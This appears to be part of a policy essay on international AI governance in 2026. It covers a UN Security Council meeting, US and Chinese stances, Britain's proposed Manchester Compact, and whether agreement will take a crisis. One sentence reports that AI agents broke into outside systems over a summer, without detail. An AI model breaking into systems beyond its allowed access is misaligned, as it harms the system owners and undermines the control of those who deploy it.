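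On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency, justified the subject by arguing that AI spreads dangerous skills in hacking, biology and chemistry. The requests below are compiled from accounts by Xinhua, Stanciuc, the Center on International Cooperation, The News International (*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026) and Shang and Tan (2026, for Xinhua in Chinese).

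| Speaker | What the speaker wanted |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Licences for frontier AI, shared incident reporting and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and rapid reports of incidents |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Narrow agreements that all countries can support, common tests and ways to verify commitments |
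| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | More open-source AI and fuller disclosure of incidents |
| France | Common rules made through the UN and a global governance mechanism |
| Britain | Transparent companies and better protection against accidents |
| United States | No pause, and no move towards global governance |
| China | Global governance, open-source cooperation and public oversight of companies |
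| Russia | Human control of AI under national rules, with talks between governments based on consensus |
| Liberia | Collective defences before a disaster, without too much or too little regulation |

The company leaders asked for more international cooperation than the American government was willing to accept. Altman told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Bengio rejected the idea that companies were trapped in a race, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Each company can slow down, but one that did so alone would still have to worry about the others, which is the problem an agreement is supposed to solve.

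The UN's other new forum is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss AI. The General Assembly opened it in September 2025, and delegates focused on economic, social and scientific questions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Like the scientific panel, it excludes military AI. Countries without frontier developers can state their views there, but the forum cannot impose obligations on the countries where those developers are based.

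### American and Chinese positions

The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A year later he said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces this position to the AI Action Plan, in which the administration objected to "burdensome regulations" and to Chinese influence in international bodies. The administration would prefer other countries to adopt American technology, and American standards with it.

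The United States has been more willing to deal with China directly. Under the September agreement, the two governments set up the incident channel and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange planned for November (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and help keep human judgment in command. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The administration's position therefore allows for talks about accidents and testing but leaves very little room for limits on training.

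China presents itself as the defender of global governance. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". Beijing has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, and it called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" (Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). These positions suit a country that is behind in AI, because sharing technology and limiting dominance would disadvantage the leader more.

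China's support for governance may also stop short of inspections. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. They also see no reason for the United States to accept international limits when it can regulate its own companies. If they are right, methods that check computing without revealing weights would help with China's objection but would not remove the American one, which is a political objection to the authority of an international body.

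### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to bring both countries into a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

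The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement, since it includes the United States, China, the EU and large developing countries. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of Washington and Beijing. "Human control" is so broad a term that both could endorse it without changing what they do. Independent checks would change more than any other part of the plan, and the two governments will probably resist them most.

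### Whether agreement will take a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that better summits will not overcome this deadlock, and that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis makes inaction too damaging. The Chernobyl accident, for example, led to new rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter international standards for banks. The researchers do not want a crisis, and they do not expect one to produce good rules by itself, since they consider the response to Covid-19 disjointed. They argue that governments should therefore prepare now by drafting treaties they could adopt quickly, agreeing on red lines, giving national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers and developing ways to shut models down.

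Events in 2026 partly support the view that rival states reach agreements only after a disaster. The Security Council meeting and the US-China incident channel both followed a summer in which AI agents broke into outside systems, though both the incidents and the response were fairly mild. But some earlier agreements came before any disaster. States banned nuclear weapons from Antarctica in 1959, from orbit in 1967 and from the seabed in 1971. These bans were easy to accept because no country had to give up weapons it already relied on there. Limits on AI capabilities that nobody has yet built would have some of the same advantage if governments agreed on them before any country came close to building them.

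A crisis could also make agreement harder. If an attack killed many people and each government blamed the other, they would be less willing to admit inspectors. If the crisis began with one country gaining a decisive lead, that country might have no reason to negotiate. The preparations that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend would be useful whether a crisis helped or hindered agreement, so their advice is more convincing than their prediction.

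### Whether talks do harm

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors, and inspectors kept the programme frozen for eight years. In 2002 American officials accused it of secretly working on enriched uranium, a second route to the bomb that the agreement failed to cover. The deal collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Some critics usually cite this case to argue that negotiations are worse than useless because a rival can use them to gain time, but the freeze did hold for the programme it covered. A treaty that counted only large training runs would have a similar gap, because it would miss progress in efficiency.

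The United States could negotiate with China without pausing its own research, so talks need not delay it, and the danger of being tricked is small until limits take effect. After that, the danger depends on how well each side can detect cheating and how quickly it could resume work.

Talks can also give governments an excuse for doing nothing at home. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, although a parliamentary committee called for such a law in September, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Companies can likewise use future standards to justify not adopting stricter ones now. Governments could reduce this danger by passing laws on testing and incident reports while they negotiate. Such laws need no foreign consent, and they would require companies to keep records,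 most of which an international inspector would later need.
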